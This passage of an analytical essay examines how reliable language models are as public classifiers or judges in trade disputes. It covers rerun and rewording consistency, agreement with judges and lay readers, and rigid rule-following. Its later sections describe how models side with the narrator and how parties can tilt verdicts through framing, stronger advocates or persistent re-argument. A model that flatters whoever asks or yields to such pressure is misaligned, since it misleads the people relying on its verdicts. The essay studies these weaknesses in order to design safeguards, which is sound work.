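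An overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to each of 500 prompts, with ties allowed, and then ran the same test again. The total score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. That is acceptable for ranking models, but a retailer that loses its suppliers because of a chance verdict gains nothing when another retailer is cleared by chance.

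Verdicts change mostly in close cases. In a small trial from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed roughly a third of the time.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models, including several from 2026. Each model received an instruction twice and then a reworded version twice, which separated the effect of rewording from the variation that occurs when the wording stays the same. For example, one version of a yes-or-no question might ask whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". In another task, the models rated how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models gave the same answer. Llama 3 8B is a small, older model.

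| Model | Yes or no, same wording | Yes or no, reworded | Rating 1–5, same wording | Rating 1–5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 73.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 66.8 |

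Newer models are not clearly more consistent when asked the same question again, since the older Llama 3 8B repeats its answers more reliably than any of the newer models here. The newer models look better when questions are reworded, although Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, lost the most agreement of the sixteen models with usable results on every task. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least, and an older Gemini Flash ranked near the bottom. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim a trend, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, maker and training. Among three sizes of one Qwen model, the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

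The test included no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies, and no independent judge checked that each pair of instructions meant the same thing. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version, partly because one of its reworded instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. High agreement can be misleading, because a model that ignored the question and answered "permitted" at random 95 percent of the time would match itself in 90.5 percent of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes the related criticism that simple agreement rates overstate how well models tell cases apart.

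Some current models, then, seem steady enough on plain yes-or-no questions for suppliers to ask separately. It is less clear whether they would be as steady on split appeals, so somebody should run the 500 questions again on 2026 models. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the average effect of rewording fell by 59 percent. A public classifier should therefore ask for "forbidden" or "permitted" rather than a score.

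The software between the supplier and the model also affects how consistent the answers are. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its yes-or-no answers 100 percent of the time when the researchers called it directly, but 91 percent of the time through an agent program that sent questions in groups of fifty. On the ratings, its repeat agreement fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent. These results come from one model and one program, but the suppliers' agents would all reach the classifier through some software.

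### Choi's 2,000 rewordings and the classifier reply

In 2025 Jonathan Choi repeated Arbel and Hoffman's test of five contract scenarios, using 2,000 paraphrases of each, a hundred times as many as they had used. He found the models unreliable when the wording changed. *Not ready for the bench* adds that the pattern differed from model to model.

Some of the variation in such tests may come from the scoring. For example, a program that expects "Party 1" might reject "the first party". In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models' test scores varied much less across wordings when another language model marked the answers. They concluded that recent models handle rewording better than researchers had believed. But they studied models taking tests, and Bellibatlu and colleagues still found a loss when the judging model could answer only yes or no. Padolsey reports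 in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that some 2025 models changed their classification of ambiguous items nearly every time he altered the template or the order of the categories.

*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber et al., 2025) accepts Choi's result but applies it only to models that generate text. Kieffaber and co-authors ran a smaller version of Choi's test on their own arbitration system, Arbitrus, which they describe as a classifier. They report that it was perfectly consistent across all the wordings.

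A text generator writes its verdict token by token. A classifier has a fixed list of labels. It converts the case into numbers, computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, so there are no sampled words to send the verdict in another direction. ("Classifier" here refers to a kind of program. A public classifier could use either kind.)

Using a dedicated decision model does seem to make verdicts more consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested one called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a stated criterion. Jev judged one set of cases five times and changed its verdict at least once on 2.9 percent of them, all with average probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. A language model called Luna judged a different set of 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. Jev was cheaper and faster than the language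 models, but it tended to be wrong on the same cases as they were.

A judge model can also work much like a classifier. In the earlier example, where "violation" had a probability of 90 percent, the operator could read that probability and record "violation" every time, instead of letting the program draw the other answer once in ten. This only works if the verdict comes before the reasons, because otherwise the probability depends on which reasons the model happens to write. Removing the reasons may change the verdicts. When Yorke asked for verdicts without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of prompts with changed results was 28.2 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns.

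Rewording is a harder problem for the classifier's defenders. A classifier still takes words as its input, and nothing in its design ensures that "has not paid" and "is late in paying" receive the same score. The claim about Arbitrus depends on the test, which its makers ran themselves. The companion article *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) has three authors, two of whom are executives of the company that sells the system, and the company has applied for a patent. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) reported that the makers' earlier test used 100 invented scenarios. An outside group could repeat both tests, and should also measure accuracy, since a program that answered "forbidden" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

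Kieffaber and his co-authors say that a judge's highest purpose is "amendable consistency". This is close to what the coordination model requires. It is a more modest goal than it sounds, because the consistent answer may be wrong as long as somebody can correct it.

Developers could also train models to be consistent. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewarded a small model for giving the same information to prompts that differed in ways that should not matter, and its answers varied less afterwards. They tested this on job and investment advice, so it is not yet known whether it would help with verdicts on conduct.

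### Ten partners, seven refusals

The suppliers' boycott is much more likely to succeed if the model's answer is stable. Suppose the retailer has ten suppliers and will pay the judgment if at least seven of them refuse its orders. Each supplier privately gives the same text to the same model and follows the answer. If the answer is "forbidden" 60 percent of the time, an average of six suppliers refuse, and the boycott succeeds in only 38 percent of cases. When it fails, typically about five suppliers have given up a sale for nothing. If the answer is "forbidden" 90 percent of the time, the boycott succeeds in 99 percent of cases.

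The operator could instead ask the model once and publish the answer for everyone. The partners then all refuse or all trade, so nobody refuses alone. But if the model returns "forbidden" 60 percent of the time, the operator has a 40 percent chance of publishing the minority answer. Asking many times and publishing the majority answer would be safer. The table gives the chance of a successful boycott under each method.

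| Method | Model says "forbidden" 40% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner asks privately | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Operator publishes one draw | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Operator publishes the majority of 101 draws | 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Publishing a single draw can give worse results than private questions. If the model has a 90 percent chance of answering "wrongful", ten private answers almost always produce the seven refusals needed for a boycott, but with a single published draw the retailer escapes one time in ten. If the chance is 40 percent, a single draw leads to a boycott 40 percent of the time, against 5 percent with private questions. In the earlier cheating-seller example, honesty paid only if the label came out "wrongful" at least 68 percent of the time. If each draw has a 60 percent chance of being "wrongful", a single draw would fall short of that threshold,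 but the majority of 101 draws would comfortably exceed it.

How many times an operator needs to ask a model the same question depends on how close the case is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to two OpenAI models 50 times and found that, on average, a majority vote over 11 answers was enough to match the 50-answer verdict with 95 percent probability. A model that splits 60 to 40 needs about 65 answers for the same confidence in its majority answer, and one that splits 51 to 49 needs nearly 7,000. An operator would do better to send a case that close to people long before collecting that many answers.

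More draws cannot correct a bias. If the model confuses disputed invoices with unpaid judgments, and so wrongly outputs "forbidden" 70 percent of the time, the majority answer from 101 draws will almost certainly be wrong. Padolsey gives the same warning about repetition in general.

Taking a majority vote can magnify the effect of wording. Suppose a model returns "forbidden" 60 percent of the time when the statement of facts reads "has not paid" and 40 percent of the time when it reads "is late in paying". Single draws from the two versions would disagree 52 percent of the time, only slightly more often than two draws from the same version. Majority verdicts from 101 draws each would disagree about 96 percent of the time, so the wording would almost always determine the verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Yagubyan, with fifty repeats per question, in which switching between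 equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

The operator could reduce this problem by fixing many wordings of the instruction in advance and spreading its draws over them, for instance five draws on each of 21 versions. This would make Choi's test part of the procedure. The statement of facts is harder to standardise because the people who supply it have a stake in the result and may word it to favour the outcome they want.

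Publishing one verdict also settles only one dispute. Suppose a second retailer has a case with identical facts, and the model gives one verdict 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The two retailers would get different verdicts 48 percent of the time if each verdict came from a single draw, and about 4 percent of the time if each came from a majority of 101 draws. The operator could avoid this by copying the first retailer's label, but somebody would have to decide whether the two cases were alike.

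## Do the verdicts match those of people?

People disagree about whether two cases are alike, and they disagree just as much about whether forty days is too long to leave a court judgment unpaid. A judge might say that the winner can collect the debt but that owing it does not stop the loser from trading. A moderator applying a trade association's written policy would look up how many days it allows. Annotators, whom researchers pay to label examples, may go by their own sense of fairness, and suppliers with unpaid invoices of their own may be harsher than any of them.

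The members of each group also disagree with one another. If 60 percent of suppliers would forbid an order, a model that classified it as forbidden would match the majority but only 60 percent of individual suppliers, and no model could match more. Before testing a model, an operator must therefore decide which group it should match and whether to compare it with individuals or with the majority. The coordination model gives a reason to choose the traders whose refusals make a boycott work, since they will abandon a source that misses too many of the wrongs done to them. The retailer might reasonably prefer that the model match judges instead.

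### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a model and a human reviewer each label the same 100 orders:

| | Reviewer forbids | Reviewer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model forbids | 5 | 5 |
| Model permits | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 orders. But each forbids only ten, so they would agree on most orders even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would forbid an order 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent) and both would permit it 81 percent of the time, which makes 82 percent agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

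κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If the model and the reviewer had each forbidden half the orders and still agreed on 90 percent of them, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80.

The effect can be large. In the German incitement test, the legal expert found only nine of 102 posts illegal. A program that cleared every post would have agreed with the expert 91 percent of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

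Kappa also gives equal weight to wrongly forbidden and wrongly permitted orders. In the table, the model misses half of the orders that the reviewer would forbid, and the reviewer would reject half of the model's "forbidden" labels. The second figure matters more to a retailer facing a boycott, so an operator should publish both alongside kappa.

### Two experiments with federal judges

The best-known comparisons with judges repeat experiments that other researchers had already run on people. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided. The appeal was based on a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Across its four versions, the materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically,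 and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way in the original experiment, while the judges had responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, puts GPT-4o's rate of following precedent at over 90 percent and the students' at 85 percent. It also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65 percent of the time. Posner described a weaker effect in a lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, saying that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges at the margins. The human sample was also small. If each judge saw one version, about eight judges decided each version.

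The case was also unusually simple in one respect, because neither the model nor the judges had to decide which witness to believe. Rapoport (2025), writing with a bankruptcy judge, reports that they received a set of facts, briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. A public classifier that works from typed-in facts would be in much the same position, so the experiment resembles its task more closely than it resembles a trial.

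Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a passenger is hurt in a traffic accident while a friend is giving her a ride, and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. Lawtee explains in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing doctrine was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reportedly reached the legally correct result in 100 percent of cases, and the judges did so in 52 percent.

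A passage of the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News defines an error as a departure from the law, but adds that some departures may be legitimate. When the doctrine is a standard, judges have discretion, and using it may lead them to a result that a surface reading would not suggest. Discretion can't explain all of the gap. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and according to the University of Chicago Law School some judges also made plain factual or legal mistakes.

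Following the law 52 percent of the time would be very bad for coordination, even if every departure were wise. If each judge had that chance of following the law in every version, two judges with the same case would agree about half the time. Such a judge would also fail to deter the cheating seller in the earlier example, because deterrence there required at least a 68 percent chance of a "wrongful" label.

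GPT-5's perfect score is consistent with the unstable answers that models gave to the 500 split appeals. The researchers could derive the experiment's answer from the doctrine, whereas each of those appeals had divided the judges who heard it. A model may be very reliable when the law determines the answer and still be inconsistent when it doesn't.

### Law or justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the same tendency on a much larger scale, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances, and compared the models' decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

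People weighed the law against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions, and models told to decide justly disregarded the law. Models became somewhat less strict when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. This is to be expected, since the study compared many people with only three models. But the comparison still matters to the suppliers, who could either ask fifty lawyers or ask one model fifty times.

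People who think strictness suits a public classifier can point to impersonality, one of Hadfield and Weingast's legal attributes. If a sad story changes a retailer's label, traders cannot predict the label from the facts the rule mentions. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and argues that anyone committed to textualism, the view that judges should apply a law's words as written, must welcome machine judges. He bases this argument on a hypothetical model that already reads legal texts far better than the typical federal judge.

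Posner draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, which give judges' formal reasons but leave out much of what influences their decisions. If he is right, GPT-5's score shows how well it learned that story, and the judges may know something the opinions leave out.

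A third experiment suggests that a model's labels might be stricter than people's in commerce. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes Katz's work on contracts in which one side suffers genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right.

If a warehouse fire keeps the retailer from paying by day thirty and it asks for two more weeks, a classifier that strictly applies a thirty-day rule still classifies nonpayment as forbidden on day 31. Many suppliers might find that harsh, and some would ship anyway, which would weaken later boycotts. Telling the model to be fair would be a poor remedy, because Katz and Zamir's results suggest that it might then fail to apply the rule to anyone.

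The suppliers could instead write a hardship exception into the rule, such as fourteen extra days after a documented fire or flood. The supplier who is owed the money could also agree to wait, and the register could record the debt as no longer due. The classifier would still apply the rule strictly, the leniency would come from the supplier, and other traders could check the reason for the "permitted" verdict. This second option only works if she hears the request herself. If her agent handles it and behaves as GPT-4o did, it will almost always refuse.

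Strictness therefore looks like an advantage for rules about dates and sums, because people can make the exceptions openly. It is a drawback for open-textured terms such as "good faith", because applying them requires the kind of weighing that the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did not do.

They also found that providing precedents or requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions. The weak effect of precedents is bad news for the Model Specification Institution, which relies on labelled examples to steer its model. Earlier judgments made no clear difference in the Dutch bankruptcy test either. GPT-4o did follow precedent in the war crimes appeal, perhaps because precedent was the law there, while in the invented cases the models already had a rule to apply. The institution should check whether its examples change any verdicts. Its plan to have the model predict what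 juries would decide looks better, since asking for predictions was one of the few things that brought the models' decisions closer to people's.

### Ordinary readers

Most traders are not lawyers, so ordinary readers may be a better standard than judges for whether a published rule covers a case. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the fuller version of *Not ready for the bench*, compared models' answers with those of more than 1,300 American native speakers of English. Their survey answers provide the kind of outside measure that Grimmelmann and colleagues asked for. Each of the 138 scenarios quoted a definition from an insurance policy and described a loss, and about thirty people per scenario said whether the policy covered it.

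The researchers put the same scenarios to 15 models in nine question formats. The simplest was a yes-or-no question about whether the policyholder was covered. Others reversed the options, offered lettered answers, or had the model agree or disagree with a statement. One of the questions, whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, is confusing even for people. They read each verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words instead of letting it write an answer.

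Some models' answers barely depended on the facts. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 92 percent of the scenarios, and three of those gave it to all 138. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 scenarios, but in all nine on only five. For the instruction-tuned, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree or disagree with changed from "is covered" to "is not covered".

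Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered", and tested how well the difference predicted the share of people who said "covered". They used R², the fraction of the variation in people's answers that the difference explains, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). GPT-4 reached 0.60 in its best format and the large Llama model 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27.

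The researchers turned GPT-4's leanings into verdicts, which matched the majority of people in 83 percent of scenarios. A program that always answered "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. If GPT-4 also answered "covered" in 61 percent of scenarios, kappa would be about 0.64. The 83 percent somewhat overstates GPT-4's agreement with people, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between its two verdicts.

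One of the worst misses concerned a sculptor who filled her upstairs bath with paint, only for the bath to crack and the paint to ruin her walls. Her policy covered "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and the question was about the words "internal source". GPT-4 leaned heavily towards coverage, while only 17 percent of people thought she was covered. The model may have based its answer on the bath, which is an internal source, without accounting for the fact that paint is not water. A classifier asked only whether the retailer's debt is "final" could make a similar mistake about a debt that the retailer has already paid.

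Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. Whether it does depends on how often individual people disagree with the majority. If the typical scenario split people 80 to 20, a person chosen at random would match the majority 80 percent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4. The models are also old, and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Larger models matched people better, so current ones may well improve on these results, but confirming that would require running the 138 scenarios again.

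Carissa Chen put more questions to models and fewer to people. Harvard Law School reports that she asked 16 commercial models 100 interpretation questions from legal history, in more than 800,000 queries. The models' answers changed over a few months, and irrelevant remarks affected them. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. She concluded that the models fail an "ordinary reader test", since a person would probably give the same answer about a tomato six months later. That seems right for tomatoes, but people may be less consistent on the hard questions that reach courts, so a fair test would ask people twice too.

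Chen still sees a use for the models. If many of them give the same answer however the question is worded, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, that answer may reflect a meaning that nearly everyone accepts. An operator could use this agreement to sort easy cases from hard ones, much as it could use a panel's split votes. Shared mistakes would limit both methods.

### What counts as reasonable

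A rule might also say that a customer must pay within a "reasonable" time. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people to put numbers on 25 such standards. The questions included how many days a firm may take to accept a contract that sets no deadline, how late a building project may run, and how much notice a landlord must give before entering a home. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

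The models' answers generally tracked the average human answer. Patel and colleagues consider this impressive for so vague a task, and they cite Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) as early evidence that chatbots share some of the patterns of thought people use in legal decisions. But the models' answers varied much less than people's, even after the researchers removed extreme human answers. The models sometimes treated a standard that varies with circumstances as a fixed rule. For example, if people's answers for a reasonable time to pay a judgment ranged from ten to sixty days, a model might answer thirty every time.

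That would help the suppliers coordinate, since they could all plan around thirty days, but it would also hide how many of them wanted ten.

Patel and colleagues also found, more worryingly, that models tended to give answers more favourable to government and corporations than people did. The models' answers were also closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. The researchers call these results initial, and some of the groups must have been small, since about 250 people answered the "reasonable" questions.

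Such a bias could damage a boycott even if average agreement was high. Suppose the public label condemns 80 percent of the conduct that large suppliers consider wrongful, but only 50 percent of the conduct that small suppliers consider wrongful. With equal numbers of each, the average is 65 percent, above the 58 percent that the less patient buyer needed in the coordination model. The large suppliers would keep following the label, but impatient small suppliers would have no reason to. An operator should therefore report agreement separately for every group whose refusals it needs.

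### Examiners, moderators and annotators

Experts are a harder standard to meet. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, so its members are experts in judging purchasing conduct. Candidates for membership answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyse a case in writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, with tools for looking up statutes and earlier rulings.

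The models performed satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but all of them failed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued weakly. The researchers had tuned their system on five earlier exams, where its results had looked good. They also had models grade the answers, and these grades often differed from the official committee's. An operator that used one model to check another's verdicts could therefore approve work that experts would fail.

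Writing a judgment is a larger task than returning a label, so the failure is weaker evidence about a classifier's verdicts than about the reasons it would publish with them. Karp and colleagues also distinguish formal questions, such as whether a party filed its protest in time, which have definite answers and are easier to check. Whether the retailer filed its appeal in time is one such question.

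Trained moderators usually apply a written policy to one case after another, much as a public classifier does. How often they agree with a model therefore depends on the policy as well as the model. For example, moderators are more likely to disagree about whether an agent acted "promptly" than about whether it acted within "thirty days". If two moderators trained on the same policy often disagree, the operator should clarify the policy before blaming the model.

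Lay annotators cost less, but they may apply a different standard from experts. In the German test, the mostly lay annotators agreed with the best models' flags more often than the legal expert did. The expert's sample had too few illegal posts to show how much the two standards differ, but an operator whose rule has a technical meaning would be unwise to test a model only against laypeople's verdicts. Even trained annotators disagree with each other, so a model that matched one of those in *Know Your Limits* 81 percent of the time would be doing about as well as a second annotator.

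An operator that has chosen its reference group also needs enough violations in the sample. If people would forbid one order in ten, a random sample of 400 orders contains only about 40 violations. If the model catches 36 of those, its estimated catch rate is 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. People would have to label nearly 4,000 orders to reduce that margin to 3 points, or the operator would have to look for likely violations and add them to the sample.

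## Can an interested party tilt the verdict?

Once a classifier is in use, its facts will come from the retailer and its suppliers, who have a stake in the verdict, unlike the people who label test orders. Any of these parties could describe events in its own favour, use a more skilful advocate or make a false accusation. The retailer might also benefit without trying, if its agent runs on the same model as the classifier and the classifier is biased towards writing like its own.

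### Telling the story

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person asking. Many tests for it use the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), models cleared the writer in 42 percent of the cases where readers had found the writer at fault. Rates for individual models ranged from 18 to 65 percent.

In another test, which needs no vote, researchers describe the same quarrel once from each side and check whether the model clears the narrator both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model that does so has contradicted itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. A deliberately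 sycophantic persona in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 pairs, or 63 percent. If a public classifier behaved like this, the retailer and the unpaid supplier could each obtain a favourable verdict and show it to everyone else.

A more neutral account of a quarrel can change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the forum and had a model rewrite each in several ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was to blame. When the models judged unchanged posts again, 8.3 percent of their verdicts were inconsistent. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, but retelling the quarrel in the third person changed 27.3 percent.

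When given the third-person versions, models less often blamed only the writer or only the other party, and more often blamed both or neither. A neutral retelling therefore did more than cancel a bias towards the teller, and without correct answers to compare with, nobody can say which version produced better verdicts. In a much smaller test in *What Did They Mean?* (2026), answers aligned with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, which suggests that restatement helps somewhat.

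Crude pleading doesn't seem to work. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the writer slightly more often. In *BayesBench* (2026), users who told their story defensively drew more sympathy than users who blamed themselves, but for most models the average error in the final verdict barely changed. A retailer would do better to describe its cash-flow problems calmly than to insist it did nothing wrong.

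The way a party puts the question matters more. In a sample that van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced across verdict types, models that had to choose a label blamed the writer alone 38.2 percent of the time. That fell to 9.2 percent when the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge, and they often gave supportive advice instead. *SWAY* (2026) found that six models tended to agree more with a position when the question's wording favoured it, though the effect was weaker for moral disputes than for questions of preference. An operator can prevent both effects by controlling the wording of the question and requiring a label, but those safeguards are missing when a supplier casually asks her own assistant whether the retailer is behaving badly.

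Rewording one party's account can't recover a fact that the party left out, such as the retailer's appeal. The operator therefore needs to hear from the retailer too, but hearing both sides doesn't remove the bias if the model's input shows which party is asking.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, each with a paragraph from either side. The model always saw both paragraphs, and only the labels changed, so that "my side" in one prompt became "their side" in another. Changing the labels moved the gap between the scores of the two possible answers in favour of the user, by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for a small Qwen model. A shift of 9.3 could take a model from a 1 percent chance of choosing a party to a 99 percent chance, although in lopsided cases it might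 not change the verdict. Christian and Mazor do not report how many verdicts changed.

Telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user made it favour the other party. Asking a fresh copy of the model about "Person D" and "Person Q", without revealing which was the user, worked better. But when GPT-4.1 saw the fresh copy's answer and could still give a different one, it followed that answer 83 percent of the time when the answer favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't.

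A public classifier can use the blind verdict. The operator would collect both accounts, replace the parties' names with random letters, and never tell the model who had complained. A reader can still guess which account comes from a large retailer, but blinding removes the label that caused the bias in Christian and Mazor's experiment.

### The better advocate

Once both sides can submit arguments, the retailer can try to win by arguing better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They used 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then read one argument for each side and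 decided the cases.

The advocates in each trial were different models, and chance determined which side each one argued. If a judge model ignored the quality of advocacy, every advocate would therefore win about half its cases. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. A p of 0.2 means that the stronger advocate won 70 percent of the time.

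Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. When the two advocates furthest apart in skill met, the stronger one won 63 to 90 percent of the time. The table gives results, in percent, for six of the judge set-ups. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes when the parties swap order | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
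|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69 | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70 | 82 | 26 | 93 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 63 | 58 | 82 |

GPT-5 nano appears hard to persuade in the first two columns, probably because it was failing to tell good arguments from bad ones. It reversed more than half its verdicts when the same arguments were presented in the opposite order. A judge that decided by coin toss would have a p of zero. The leading models also resisted one-sided arguments, which suggests that they were relying on their own view of the case.

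In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11 percent of trials when it read the opposing argument in a new conversation, and in 55 percent when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. An operator should therefore start a new conversation for every rehearing, so that a disappointed party can't keep arguing until the model changes its verdict.

Judges should be open to persuasion, because the right to a hearing would mean little if no argument could change the result. A stronger advocate may win by raising a point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. In all eight match-ups, each between two copies of one model, the copy with the summary won more often, though only one difference was statistically significant. Legal content therefore has some effect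 on the verdict.

The quality of the arguments doesn't seem to fully explain the verdicts. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both graduates, like the judge models, rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. Some judge models also had biases that an advocate could exploit. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer separate arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more.

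Good advocates influence human judges too. Suttle and Lillis ran no trials with human judges, so it's unclear whether a 60 percent win rate is higher or lower than a court would produce. Human and model judges may also respond to different things. In Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal, a sympathetic defendant influenced the federal judges but not GPT-4o. One clear advantage of facing a model is that an advocate can rehearse on a copy of it before the hearing.

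For the suppliers, the size of the shift matters most in doubtful cases. Suppose half the wrongs a supplier suffers are clear and the classifier labels all of them as forbidden, while the other half are hard cases. With evenly matched advocates, it labels half of the hard cases as forbidden, so it covers 75 percent of the wrongs she suffers. If the retailer's advocate wins 70 percent of the hard cases, coverage falls to 65 percent, and if it wins 90 percent, coverage falls to 55 percent. The less patient buyer in the coordination model needed 58 percent, so she would abandon the classifier at 55 percent.

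The operator could reduce this advantage by having a single advocate model write the arguments for both sides, using facts that each party supplied. It could also run every case in both orders and refer a case to people if the verdict changed. With the leading models in the table, the verdict would change in 11 to 18 percent of cases as hard as these appeals.

### False accusations

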